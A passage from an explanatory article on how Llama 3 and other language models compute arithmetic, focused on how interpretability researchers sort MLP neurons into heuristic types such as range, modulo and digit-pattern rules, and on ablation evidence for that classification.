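# Sorting Arithmetic Neurons in Language Models into Heuristic Types

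## How a language model answers an addition prompt, and what a neuron does in it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the prompt "226 - 68 =", a capable one continues with "158", although nobody wrote a subtraction routine into it. It learned its procedure during training, which adjusted the network's billions of internal numbers until it predicted text well. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures by looking inside the network. They have found that a small share of the network's units, called neurons, does most of the computation for arithmetic, and that many of these neurons respond to patterns a person can name. For example, one neuron responds when the result (the correct answer) lies between 150 and 180, and another responds to numbers that end in 8.

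Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues sorted thousands of these neurons into types based on such patterns (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024). Other researchers describe the same computation as a combination of waves, without any types. It is not obvious whether the types reflect real divisions among the neurons or are categories that people have imposed on continuous variation.

### Numbers as tokens

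Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Tokenizers split numbers in different ways. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how an older method, which builds the vocabulary by merging frequent strings, can give 710 a single token but split 711 into pieces. The first two generations of Llama, Meta's family of openly released models, cut every number into single digits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits. The choice affects performance. When Singh and Strouse put commas into long sums, so that GPT-3.5 received three-digit groups counted from the right instead of the left, its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%.

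Much of the neuron-level work on arithmetic uses Llama 3 models, which have one token for each integer from 0 to 999 (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*). Longer numbers take several tokens. *IGC* (2025), which proposes building a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, documents that the tokenizer groups their digits in threes from the left. Two older open models, GPT-J and Pythia, have single tokens for integers up to 361 and 557 respectively, according to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025).

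Llama 3 receives "226 - 68 =" as four tokens and answers with a fifth, so it must produce "158" in one pass through the network, without writing out any working. The token for 226 is only an index in the vocabulary and doesn't show the digits 2, 2 and 6, so the model must have learned anything it knows about digits in training. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that split numbers into digits may compute differently. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) name the widely used Qwen and Gemma families among the models that split numbers this way.

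### Layers, neurons and value vectors

Inside the model each token has a vector attached to it, a list of a few thousand numbers. It starts out as a stored description of the token and changes as it passes through the layers, of which Llama-3-8B (the version with eight billion parameters) has 32. Researchers call this running internal state the residual stream. Each layer changes it only by addition:

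new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention consists of separate units called heads, each of which can copy information from an earlier token to a later one. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, contains the neurons and processes each token separately.

A single neuron does very little. In the simple MLP of GPT-J and Pythia, neuron n multiplies the incoming state x with a key vector kₙ, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum, x·kₙ, is the pre-activation. A nonlinearity σ, which is a fixed curve that flattens low values, turns it into the activation, aₙ = σ(x·kₙ). The neuron then adds its value vector vₙ to the state, scaled by the activation. Leaving aside a constant term, the whole layer is the sum of these contributions:

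MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A neuron's value vector is fixed after training and only its activation changes from prompt to prompt, so one number per prompt is enough to record what the neuron contributed.

Llama 3 has a gated MLP, in which each activation is the product of two terms computed from the state x: aₙ = σ(x·gₙ) × (x·kₙ), where gₙ is a second key vector. The sum over value vectors is unchanged. It is harder to explain why an activation is high on a given prompt because it now depends on two numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on GPT-J for this reason.

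After the last layer, the model compares the final token's state with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the model's top-ranked answer. Nikankin and colleagues give the example of neuron 12439 in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B. It activates strongly on subtraction prompts whose result is between 150 and 180, and its value vector raises the logits of the tokens in that range. When the result is 158, the neuron raises the logit of 158 along with those of about thirty other candidates, and other neurons are needed to narrow these down.

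### Reading the state and disturbing it

The logit lens applies the model's final comparison with the vocabulary to the state at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, ran it on 1,000 three-digit additions in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. The correct sum first ranked highest between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30 (45.4% of cases). The lens also works on a single value vector. Nikankin and colleagues report that the ten highest-scoring number tokens for neuron 9208 in layer 31 are the numbers from 250 to 259.

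A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict the result from the internal state, so it can detect information that the vocabulary comparison misses. Yan's probes reached close to 100% accuracy by layer 19, several layers before any correct sum ranked first under the lens.

A probe or a lens can find the answer in a part of the model that the model's output does not depend on, so evidence about causes has to come from interventions, such as removing that part. Mamidanna and colleagues found only two attention heads in Llama-3-8B whose output consistently shows the answer through the lens, head 3 in layer 26 and head 18 in layer 28. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed at 100% each time heads with those same labels were removed.

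Activation patching is the most telling of these. Nikankin and colleagues run the model on a second prompt, say "21 + 17 =", and store its activations. Then they run "226 - 68 =" and, partway through, overwrite one component's activation with the stored one. If the component matters, the model should drift from 158 towards 38. They score the drift with a formula from earlier work. With r and r′ for the two results, P for probabilities before the patch and Q for those after it,

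effect = ½ × [ (Q(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − Q(r)) / Q(r) ]

Suppose the patch halves the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and doubles that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02. Both terms equal 1, and the effect is also 1. Each component's rank depends on its average effect over many pairs of prompts.

Ablation is a cruder method that replaces an activation with zero or with its average over many prompts. Setting neuron 12439 to zero on "226 - 68 =" removes whatever the neuron had added to the logit of 158. If the model now gives a wrong answer, its correct answer depended on that neuron for this prompt. Using the average disrupts the model less, because it keeps what the component contributes to arithmetic prompts in general and removes only what is particular to this one.

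Faithfulness turns ablation around. Researchers keep a chosen set of components, the circuit, ablate everything else, and ask how much of the model's performance survives. Nikankin and colleagues measure performance by the normalized logit NL, the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token:

faithfulness = (NL(circuit) − NL(all ablated)) / (NL(full model) − NL(all ablated))

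If the full model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 0.9, faithfulness is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. This figure is easily mistaken for the share of correct answers. A normalized logit below 1 means that another token has a higher logit than the correct one, so a faithfulness just below 1 could accompany very few errors or many. Mamidanna and colleagues use "faithfulness" for a stricter measure, the share of the full model's correct answers that the reduced model also gets right, so the two groups' numbers are not comparable.

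### Where the answer comes from

In an early study, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched whole attention and MLP layers in GPT-J at every token of questions such as "How much is 11 plus 17?". The strong effects were at the last token, in attention layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20, except for one in the first MLP at the operands. This suggested that attention brings the operands and the operator to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs produce the result.

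Strong effects alone could not show that the later MLPs compute the result, since an MLP that merely passed the operands along would also show one. So Stolfo and colleagues repeated the patching with pairs of questions that have different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. In this test, patching a component should still have an effect if it carries the operands, but not if it carries the result. The later MLPs at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect in the original test and 4.4% in this one. In three other models, their share fell from between 33.5% and 43.2% to below 8%. The effect of attention was distributed across the layers roughly as before. This is a clean control, and later work has mostly added detail to its findings.

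Nikankin and colleagues worked out the details for Llama-3-8B, using 100 prompts for each of the four operators, all of which the model answers correctly. The model uses the same three attention heads for every operator. On "226 - 68 =", all three copy information to the last token. Head 21 in layer 16 copies from 226, head 2 in layer 2 from the minus sign, and head 13 in layer 15 from 68. Addition, subtraction and division need six heads each, and multiplication needs twenty. Before any copying, the first MLP adds information about each number at its own token position. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68.

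With these heads and all the MLPs, the circuit reaches an average faithfulness of 0.96. For individual operators, the faithfulness of the smallest adequate circuit ranges from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. A linear probe can extract the result with high accuracy only at the last token, and only from layer 16 on. Naganna and colleagues trained their own probes on the same model and place the start at layer 19, where accuracy first passes 50%, with a peak of 92% at layer 29 for plain arithmetic prompts. The three-layer gap is probably due to differences in how each group trained its probes and the accuracy threshold it used.

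Mamidanna and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different method. In sums of three numbers, they blocked all exchange of operand information between tokens up to layer 14, then let the last token read from the others only in layers 15 and 16. Llama-3-8B still answered correctly on 99.5% of the prompts it normally gets right. Accuracy was still 95.5% after they removed 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers. The remaining five include the two operand heads from Nikankin and colleagues' circuit. The operator head in layer 2 was not needed, presumably because the replacement averages came from prompts with the same operator. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. The logit lens showed operands after attention layers but never after MLPs, and the correct sum of larger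 numbers appeared only around layers 35 to 40.

Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons in the late MLPs one at a time and found that very few have much effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the neurons there, and replaced the others with their average activations. This gives 3,200 arithmetic neurons per operator. The sets for two operators overlap by only 54% on average (neurons in both sets, divided by neurons in either), so they treat each operator as having its own neuron circuit. Naganna and colleagues needed 100 to 500 neurons per layer for addition and subtraction, but their case was harder because the same neurons had to work for equations, word problems and Python code.

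The figure of 200 neurons per layer describes the second half of the network, because the neuron-level tests left the MLPs between the first layer and the middle layers whole. Both groups also kept only prompts that the model answers correctly, so the circuit describes how the model gets answers right.

### A neuron's behaviour on one map

Simple arithmetic is one of the few things a language model does whose inputs can be listed in full. By contrast, a neuron that responds to legal language can only be tested on a sample of sentences, and a sentence outside the sample might not fit the label. With operands from 0 to 99 there are 10,000 additions, and Kantamneni and Tegmark ran them all. Nikankin and colleagues used operands from 0 to 300, which gives 90,601 pairs. A neuron's whole behaviour on that kind of prompt fits on a single heat map, called its activation pattern, which shows its activation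 on each pair, with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other.

Many of these maps are easy to read. The map for neuron 12439 has a diagonal band, because pairs with the same difference lie on a diagonal. If a neuron depends on one operand, its map has stripes parallel to an axis. Other maps have lines at regular intervals, which are naturally described in terms of congruence. A number is congruent to 2 modulo 5 if it leaves the remainder 2 on division by 5, as 2, 7, 12 and 17 do. Nikankin and colleagues describe neuron 1463 in layer 17 this way, for both operands of an addition. Congruence can also describe a number's last digit, since 68 and 158 both end in 8 and are congruent to 8 modulo 10.

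Waves are another way to represent regular intervals. A wave of period T over the integers is a function such as cos(2πx/T), which repeats every T numbers. With T = 10, it has the same value at 68 and 158. With T = 2, it is 1 on even numbers and −1 on odd ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition uses waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together with a straight line, these waves place each number on a kind of helix.

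A number either is or isn't congruent to 2 modulo 5, whereas a wave has values in between. A cosine wave of period 5 that peaks at 2 equals 1 at 2, 7 and 12, 0.31 at the numbers next to them, and −0.81 at the numbers two steps away. On a heat map, a neuron whose activation strictly matched "2 modulo 5" would show thin, sharp lines, and one whose activation matched the wave would show lines with soft edges.

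## How neurons are assigned to types

A person can easily spot a diagonal band or a set of stripes on one heat map, but Llama-3-8B has 3,200 arithmetic neurons for each of the four operators, which makes 12,800 maps. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used a program to test the neurons. They first looked through activation patterns by eye and wrote down the regularities they recognized as families of rules, such as "the result lies between a and b". The program then tested each neuron against each rule. They call a single rule a heuristic and a family of rules a heuristic type.

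### Direct and indirect heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues call neurons direct heuristics if they respond to a combination of both operands and their value vectors raise the logits of fitting answers. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 (24/12439 for short) responds to subtractions with results from 150 to 180. Indirect heuristics respond to one operand at a time, and their value vectors often supply information to later layers without raising the logit of the answer.

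Neuron 17/1463 belongs to the indirect group. It responds to operands congruent to 2 modulo 5, and nine of the ten number tokens with the highest logits in its value vector end in 2, including 2, 542 and 792. When both operands leave the remainder 2, their sum ends in 4 or 9, so none of these nine tokens can be the answer. They look more like a description of the operands. Neuron 16/360 responds when the second operand of a subtraction ends in 8, but only one of its top ten tokens ends in 8. The others include 369, 271 and 761. The logit lens doesn't show this neuron's output in a readable form.

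As Naganna and colleagues summarize it, the program uses the raw activations for rules about operands, and both the raw activations and the value vector for rules about the result.

### The matching algorithm

The program takes one neuron, one operator and one rule, and returns yes or no. It works as follows.

1. It records the neuron's activation pattern A at the last token, for operands from 0 to 300. A(i, j) is the activation for operands i and j.
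2. If the rule is about the result, the program applies the logit lens to the value vector and gets a logit for each number token. From these it builds a second map L, where L(i, j) is the logit of the correct answer for operands i and j. It multiplies the two maps cell by cell. If the rule is about an operand, it skips this step.
3. It lists all prompts that fit the rule. Their number is k.
4. It lists the k prompts with the highest values on the map from step 1 or 2.
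5. It counts the prompts that appear on both lists:

score = (prompts on both lists) / k

The neuron gets the label if the score is at least 0.6.

Because the activation scales the value vector, the product in step 2 estimates how much the neuron adds to the logit of the correct answer. Suppose a neuron's activation on "226 - 68 =" is 2 and its value vector has a logit of 0.3 for 158, so the product is 0.6. If the neuron is just as active on a prompt whose answer has a logit of zero in the value vector, it adds nothing to that answer's logit, and the prompt ranks lower on the list.

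Nikankin and colleagues exclude prompts whose result is not a single token from the comparison. All 90,601 pairs of operands remain for addition. For subtraction, 45,451 remain after pairs with a negative result are removed. Only about 6% remain for multiplication, since most products exceed the limit of 1,000. Division is integer division, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. The program handles each operator separately, so a neuron can have different labels for addition and subtraction.

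One example uses neuron 29/2850, addition, and the rule "the result lies between 150 and 180". The program records the neuron's activation on every pair of operands, such as 130 + 45. It then takes the value vector's logit for each number and enters it on the second map wherever that number is the right answer. The logit of 151, for instance, goes to 1 + 150, 2 + 149 and all other pairs with that sum. The second map therefore consists of diagonal lines, each with a single value.

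The rule fits prompts whose sums are from 150 to 180, inclusive. Any sum s up to 300 has s + 1 pairs of operands, so there are 151 + 152 + … + 181 = 5,146 such prompts. They include 145 + 14, 136 + 17 and 70 + 81, but not 12 + 181, which makes 193. The program then takes the 5,146 prompts with the highest products and counts how many fit the rule. The neuron gets the label if at least 3,088 do. A neuron with random activations and a featureless value vector would have about 292 that fit.

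The score depends only on how the prompts rank by the neuron's values. A neuron whose values are barely higher on the fitting prompts than on the rest scores the same as one whose values are a hundred times higher, and a map with soft edges can score as well as one with sharp lines. The rule determines k, regardless of how many prompts the neuron responds to. If a neuron is active on 1,000 prompts and the rule fits 5,146, small differences in its values on prompts where it is nearly inactive determine the other 4,146 of the k places.

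The two lists are equally long, so for each prompt that fits the rule but is missing from the neuron's list of strongest prompts, that list contains one that doesn't fit. At a score of exactly 0.6, 40% of the prompts that fit the rule are missing from the neuron's list, and 40% of the prompts on the neuron's list don't fit the rule.

A label about the result can also come mostly from the value vector. For example, a neuron could have the same positive activation on every prompt and a value vector with high logits only for the tokens from 150 to 180. Its activation pattern would be uniform, but the product of activation and logit would show a clean diagonal band.

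How the program treats negative activations is less clear. They are possible in Llama 3 because each activation is a product of two terms. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) write in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* that the original method ranks prompts by absolute activation, so a strongly negative value counts as a strong response. The pseudocode of Nikankin and colleagues mentions only the "top" activating prompts. In their examples, the ten highest tokens for the multiplication neuron 31/8084 all end in 0, yet one of its labels is "result ends in 5". This could happen if the neuron's activation is negative on prompts whose results end in 5 and its value vector has negative logits for numbers ending in 5, because the product of two negative values is positive.

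### The catalogue of types

Nikankin and colleagues use five types. Range, modulo and pattern rules can each apply to the first operand, the second operand or the result, so "the first operand is even" and "the result is even" are separate rules of the same type.

| Type | Condition | Parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The number lies between a and b | Lengths 10, 30, 50 and 100 (for division 2, 10 and 100) | 24/12439, subtraction: result from 150 to 180 |
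| Modulo | The number is congruent to m modulo n | n = 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15, with every remainder m | 17/1463, addition: operands congruent to 2 modulo 5 |
| Pattern | The number, written with three digits, matches a template | Fixed digits and wildcards | 16/747, subtraction: result matches 0.5 |
| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | None | 30/8806, subtraction |
| Multi-result | The result belongs to a small set | Sets of two to four results, division only | 24/9306: result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

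Range heuristics use overlapping ranges. Those of length 30 start at 0, 10, 20 and so on. A neuron's band rarely matches one of these ranges exactly, so the program gives it the nearest label. Nikankin and colleagues mention a neuron that responds to second operands from 105 to 205 and gets the label "100 to 200". If it responds equally to every number in its band, it covers 96 of the 101 numbers in the labeled range, for a score of 0.95.

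The paper's spacing formula doesn't quite fit its range labels. The formula puts starting points max(⌊length/3⌋, 10) apart, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The spacing is therefore 16 for ranges of length 50 and 33 for ranges of length 100, so no range could start at 250 or 100, yet the paper labels ranges 250 to 300 and 100 to 200. Both labels fit if "max" is a misprint for "min", but another label, 4 to 6 for division, fits neither version. These discrepancies are small, but anyone repeating the classification should take the parameters from the published code.

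**Modulo.** The eleven moduli have 83 possible remainders in total, so there are 83 modulo rules for each operand and 83 for the result. The list leaves out 10 and 100 because those remainders are a number's last digit and last two digits, which pattern rules already cover. It also leaves out 12, 14 and everything from 16 up because no neuron matched a rule with those moduli.

Some of the moduli with matching neurons are surprising. Neuron 30/9988 is labeled for multiples of 13 in both operands and the result of multiplication. Its ten highest tokens, which include 585, 936 and 546, are all multiples of 13, although decimal notation gives no simple sign of divisibility by 13. Neuron 29/1647 has the label "result congruent to 0 modulo 8" for subtraction. All ten of its highest tokens are multiples of 16 and nine are multiples of 32, so its value vector is more selective than its label.

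A **pattern** template has three places, for hundreds, tens and units, and a dot stands for any digit. Shorter numbers get leading zeros, so 5 becomes 005. The template 1.2 fits 102, 112 and so on to 192. The template 0.5, which describes the results that neuron 16/747 responds to, fits 5, 15, 25 and so on to 95. The neuron's three highest tokens are 15, 5 and 015 (the vocabulary has separate tokens for digit strings with leading zeros), but its top ten also include 764 and 762, which do not fit the template.

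A template can fix one, two or all three digits of an operand. The label "..8" for neuron 16/360 fixes only the last digit of the second operand. In multiplication, neuron 16/2956 responds to second operands that match "0.1", which fixes the first and last digits. A template that fixes all three digits matches only one number.

**Identical operands.** This rule has no parameters. For each operator, it marks the long diagonal of the heat map, where the two operands are equal, excluding prompts whose result is not a single token. The tokens such a neuron promotes depend on the operator. For subtraction the answer is always zero, and the three highest tokens for neuron 30/8806 are 0, 000 and 00.

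**Multi-result.** The program takes the prompts whose answers the neuron promotes most and searches for the smallest set of two to four results that accounts for a large enough share of them. If no such set exists, the neuron doesn't get the label. This rule is fitted to the neuron, so it is easier to satisfy than the rules for the other types, for which the program tests a fixed list of sets. Neuron 24/9306 gets the set 1, 2, 7 and 8, which has no obvious arithmetical meaning, and only 7 and 8 appear among its ten highest tokens.

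### Why one neuron can have several labels

The program tests each rule independently and keeps every label that passes. For neuron 31/9208, whose ten highest tokens are the numbers from 250 to 259, the published labels are "result from 240 to 270", "result from 250 to 300" and "result matches .5.", meaning a 5 in the tens place. All three labels cover 250 to 259, but each also covers other numbers.

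When a neuron has several labels, the reason is often that rules in the catalogue overlap. For example, a neuron that responds equally to all second operands from 155 to 185 would cover 26 of the 31 numbers in both the range 150 to 180 and the range 160 to 190, so it would pass both rules with a score of 0.84. Pattern rules can also be nested. The addition neuron 31/2919 has the labels ".6." and ".64" for the result, and every number that fits ".64" also fits ".6.". Sometimes two rules are equivalent. Neuron 30/8806 has the labels "identical operands" and "result matches 000", which select the same 301 prompts because a difference is zero exactly when the operands are equal.

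Other combinations of labels are more informative. Neuron 21/12521 has the labels "result from 150 to 180" and "result is even" for multiplication. Neither rule implies the other, and together they describe the neuron better than one alone. Its highest tokens include 170, 162, 156, 160 and 168, but also the odd numbers 171 and 169. The catalogue has no rules that join two conditions, such as "even and between 150 and 180".

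The number of labels is therefore a poor guide to how many functions a neuron performs. A neuron can also belong to more than one type, so when Naganna and colleagues compare neurons across equations, word problems and Python code, they classify each neuron separately in each format and compare the sets of types it receives.

### How the threshold was chosen

Nobody can calculate the program's error rate, because there is no independent record of which neurons respond to, for example, results from 150 to 180. Nikankin and colleagues set the threshold by hand. A lower threshold gives more neurons labels that don't describe them (false positives), and a higher one causes more neurons to miss labels that do (false negatives). The researchers estimated the number of each by inspection and chose 0.6 as a "Pareto-optimal" balance.

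A choice is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. Raising the threshold can only remove labels, so it never adds false positives or removes false negatives. Nearly every threshold is therefore Pareto-optimal, and the condition does little to narrow the choice. The choice of 0.6 over 0.5 or 0.7 must have come from a judgement about which errors matter more, and the paper gives no error counts that would let a reader check that judgement.

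The same threshold is also much stricter for some rules than for others. On the addition map, random values would score about 0.06 on "result from 150 to 180" but about 0.5 on "the first operand is even", because half of all prompts fit that rule. In later work, Naganna and colleagues nevertheless call 0.6 the recommended threshold and use it for Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models.

### How many neurons get a label

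With this catalogue and threshold, Nikankin and colleagues gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator, or about 2,900. They had chosen these neurons for their effect on the model's answers, without using the catalogue, so most of them could have matched no simple rule. The 91% shows that simple rules fit most of the important neurons to some degree, but ablation is needed to test whether the labels predict which prompts a neuron matters for.

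The remaining 9%, nearly 300 neurons per operator, have maps in which the researchers could not clearly identify a pattern. For example, the highest tokens for subtraction neuron 19/12469 include 344, 444, 445 and 333 as well as 2, 3, 4 and 5. The neuron may respond more strongly to the digits 3 and 4, but no rule in the catalogue captures this. The researchers suggest that such neurons may implement rules that people have not yet recognized, and they would like a method that finds the categories without human judgement.

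Division raises another problem with the figure. One of the published labels for division neuron 25/1402 is "result from 0 to 100". With operands up to 300, all but 299 of the 90,300 possible divisions have a result in that range. The algorithm's two lists would therefore be almost the same for any neuron, and the score could not fall below 0.99. If the program worked exactly as the paper describes, every division neuron would have at least this label. But the paper shows a division neuron with no label, 20/11020, so the program presumably had a restriction that the description omits.

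Du and colleagues labeled a far smaller share of neurons when they applied the matching rule themselves. They selected the 320 neurons with the largest effect on addition in Llama-3-8B and used the same threshold of 0.6, but only 66 neurons, about 20%, received a label. They took this as a sign that a neuron's strongest prompts give an incomplete picture of what it does. The unlabeled neurons were still among the most important for addition, and setting all 320 to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%.

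Much of the gap probably comes from the catalogue of rules. Du and colleagues wanted to change individual digits of the model's answer, so they tested only 30 rules, one for each possible digit in the ones, tens and hundreds places of the result. They did not test rules about ranges, moduli or operands. Two of the four addition neurons that Nikankin and colleagues present as examples would lose all their listed labels under this restriction: 17/1463, which responds to operands congruent to 2 modulo 5, and 16/10226, which responds to small operands.

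The tests differed in other ways too. Du and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts with operands up to 999, and they describe ranking prompts by activation alone, without multiplying by the value vector's logits. The multiplication matters most for rules about the result, the only kind they used. The 20% figure therefore doesn't refute the 91% figure, but it does show that the share of neurons with a label depends heavily on which rules are available.

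## How typed neurons combine into an answer

Nikankin and colleagues claim that Llama-3-8B answers an arithmetic prompt by adding up small contributions from many typed neurons, a mechanism they call a bag of heuristics. The word "bag" means that the order of the contributions doesn't matter, because the final logit of 158 is their sum. The contributions add up because of the model's architecture, in which every layer only adds to the internal state, but the role of the labels needs evidence. If the account is right, a neuron labeled "result from 150 to 180" should matter much more for prompts with results in that range than for other prompts.

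### From one operand to the answer

Direct heuristics raise the logits of fitting answers themselves. An indirect heuristic, such as "the second operand ends in 8", mostly affects the answer through neurons in later layers. Those neurons compute their pre-activations from the internal state, which includes whatever earlier neurons have added. If an earlier neuron m has activation aₘ and value vector vₘ, and a later neuron n has key vector kₙ, then m contributes

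aₘ × (vₘ·kₙ)

to the pre-activation of n, apart from a rescaling step at the start of each layer. The contribution is large if vₘ and kₙ point in similar directions, whether or not vₘ raises the logit of any sensible number. A neuron can therefore be important for subtraction even though the logit lens shows nothing readable in its output.

Nikankin and colleagues illustrate both roles on "226 - 68 =". One indirect neuron responds when the second operand leaves a remainder from 5 to 25 on division by 50, as 68 does. The catalogue has no rule for a band of remainders, so the program could only describe this neuron with other rules. Two direct neurons respond to results from 150 to 180 and to results that end in 8. The researchers did not trace which later neurons depend on which indirect ones. They inferred the supporting role from the neurons' large effects under patching and from value vectors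 that don't promote the answer. Labels about the result seem more common, at least for addition. Among the neurons that Naganna and colleagues found important in all three of equations, word problems and code, about four in five labels concern the result.

The bag of heuristics explains how 158 follows from several partial results, but not how the model obtains those partial results. A neuron that is active only when the result lies between 150 and 180 must receive information that depends on both operands, so the network has already done part of the subtraction before this neuron activates. A rough comparison of the operands' sizes might be enough to detect a range. Detecting a final 8 is harder, because ten pairs of last digits produce it (6 and 8, 5 and 7, and so on), and the neuron has to respond to all ten and to none of the other 90.

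### A worked example

Suppose three direct heuristics are active on "226 - 68 =" and every number from 0 to 999 starts with a logit of 0. The boosts are invented. The heuristic "result from 150 to 180" adds 2 to each of 31 logits, "result ends in 8" adds 2 to each of 100, and "5 in the tens place" adds 1 to each of 100.

| Candidate answers | Heuristics they fit | Total boost |
|---|---|---|
| 158 | All three | 5 |
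| 168, 178 | Range, ends in 8 | 4 |
| 150 to 157, 159 | Range, 5 in the tens place | 3 |
| 58, 258, 358 and so on to 958 | Ends in 8, 5 in the tens place | 3 |
| 107 other numbers | Range or ends in 8 | 2 |
| 81 other numbers | 5 in the tens place | 1 |
| The remaining 791 numbers | None | 0 |

The model's top answer is 158, although each heuristic also supports dozens of wrong answers. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Because 158's lead is small, its probability is only 6%. Many weak neurons can together produce a confident answer. If each heuristic had three identical neurons instead of one, each answer's logit would triple, 158 would lead 168 by 3 instead of 1, and its probability would rise to 86%.

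A heuristic that fits two candidates raises both equally. Only "5 in the tens place", the weakest of the three heuristics, puts 158 ahead of 168. Without the neurons for "ends in 8", all ten numbers from 150 to 159 would tie.

Extra heuristics can prevent such a tie. Suppose the model also has neurons for "result is even" and "result is congruent to 3 modulo 5". Only numbers ending in 8 fit both, so 158 would stay ahead even without the "ends in 8" neurons.

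Real neurons are less regular than this. The addition neuron 31/2919 has the labels ".6." and ".64" for the result, yet 163, 363 and 663 are among its ten highest tokens. A real value vector boosts the numbers that fit a label by unequal amounts and also boosts some that don't fit. These irregularities can decide between two close candidates.

### Removing one heuristic at a time

To test the labels, Nikankin and colleagues removed one heuristic at a time. For each one, they drew 100 prompts that fit it and 100 that don't, all of which the model answers correctly. They then set every neuron with that label to zero and measured accuracy on both sets. "226 - 68 =", for example, belongs to the fitting set for "the first operand is even". The average accuracies after ablation were:

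| Operator | Prompts that fit the heuristic | Other prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% | 30 points |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% | 24 points |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% | 9 points |
| Division | 78% | 91% | 13 points |

The paper reports an overall average drop of 29 points in accuracy on fitting prompts, from 95% before ablation. These numbers don't quite agree with the table. If the model answered all the sampled prompts correctly, accuracy before ablation should be 100%. The four averages for fitting prompts have a mean of just under 70%, which is about 25 points below 95% and 30 points below 100%. With either baseline, accuracy falls more on fitting prompts than on the others.

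Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy doesn't collapse. First, the neurons have low recall, so a neuron is not active on every prompt that fits its label. A neuron for "the first operand is even" might be inactive on "226 - 68 =", and removing it would then have no effect on that prompt. Second, each prompt fits several heuristics, so when one is removed, the others still raise the logit of the correct answer, as "even" and "congruent to 3 modulo 5" do in the worked example.

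The other prompts also lose 9 to 14 points, although their operands and results don't fit the ablated heuristic. One likely cause is that a neuron can have several labels, so removing the neurons for "result from 150 to 180" also removes some that help with even results. Another is that the labels are loose, since a neuron can pass the matching test even if many of the prompts that activate it most strongly don't fit the rule. A third is that the ablation sets neurons to zero, which is more disruptive than replacing their activations with the average.

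For multiplication, accuracy falls 20 points on prompts that fit the neurons' labels and 11 points on other prompts, so a label predicts which products depend on a neuron much less well than it predicts which sums do.

### Removing the neurons that fit one prompt

To account for the overlap between heuristics, a second experiment removed many of them together. For each prompt that the model answers correctly, Nikankin and colleagues listed the heuristics that its operands and result satisfy. They then ablated the neurons with the highest matching scores for those heuristics, up to a fixed number per layer. As a control, they ablated the same number of neurons chosen at random from heuristics that the prompt doesn't fit. Ablating the matching neurons reduced accuracy much more than the control did, both in Llama-3-8B and in the larger Llama-3-70B. In the worked example, this experiment removes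 "ends in 8", "even" and "congruent to 3 modulo 5" at once, so none of them can make up for the loss of another.

Du and colleagues also compared targeted with random ablation in Llama-3-8B, but their random neurons came from outside the arithmetic set. Accuracy stayed at 92.1% when they set 320 such neurons to zero, instead of collapsing as it had with the 320 arithmetic neurons. Naganna and colleagues found the same contrast when they removed the neurons that equations, word problems and code have in common, and the reverse when they kept only those neurons. These tests show that the selected neurons are important for arithmetic, but they don't test any labels. Nikankin and colleagues compared two groups of important, labeled neurons that differed in whether their labels fit the prompt. Their result therefore supports the labels, because a researcher can use them to predict which important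 neurons a prompt depends on from the numbers in the prompt and its answer.

However, some of this predictive success follows from how the program assigns labels, because a neuron's label has to fit its strongest prompts. The neuron is therefore likely to be strongly active on prompts that fit its label, and zeroing a large activation changes the internal state more than zeroing a small one. For rules about the result, the strongest prompts are those where the neuron adds the most to the logit of the correct answer, so removing it there should do the most harm, whatever the rule is called.

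A stricter control would compare the labels with another way of choosing neurons. Researchers could, for example, rank neurons by their activation on the prompt, or replace the catalogue with arbitrary categories such as "result from 137 to 171". If the arbitrary categories predicted the damage equally well, the types would only be a useful summary of the heat maps. Nikankin and colleagues report no such comparison. Their two groups also differ in how they were selected, because the neurons that fit the prompt are those with the highest scores, while the control neurons are drawn at random.

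The ablations are also compatible with other ways of grouping the neurons. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that heuristic neurons may belong to larger circuits that each compute one digit of the answer. If so, a neuron that responds to even results would be a single-neuron approximation of a step in the last-digit circuit, and removing it would still harm performance more on prompts with even results than on others.

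### Why the model gets some prompts wrong

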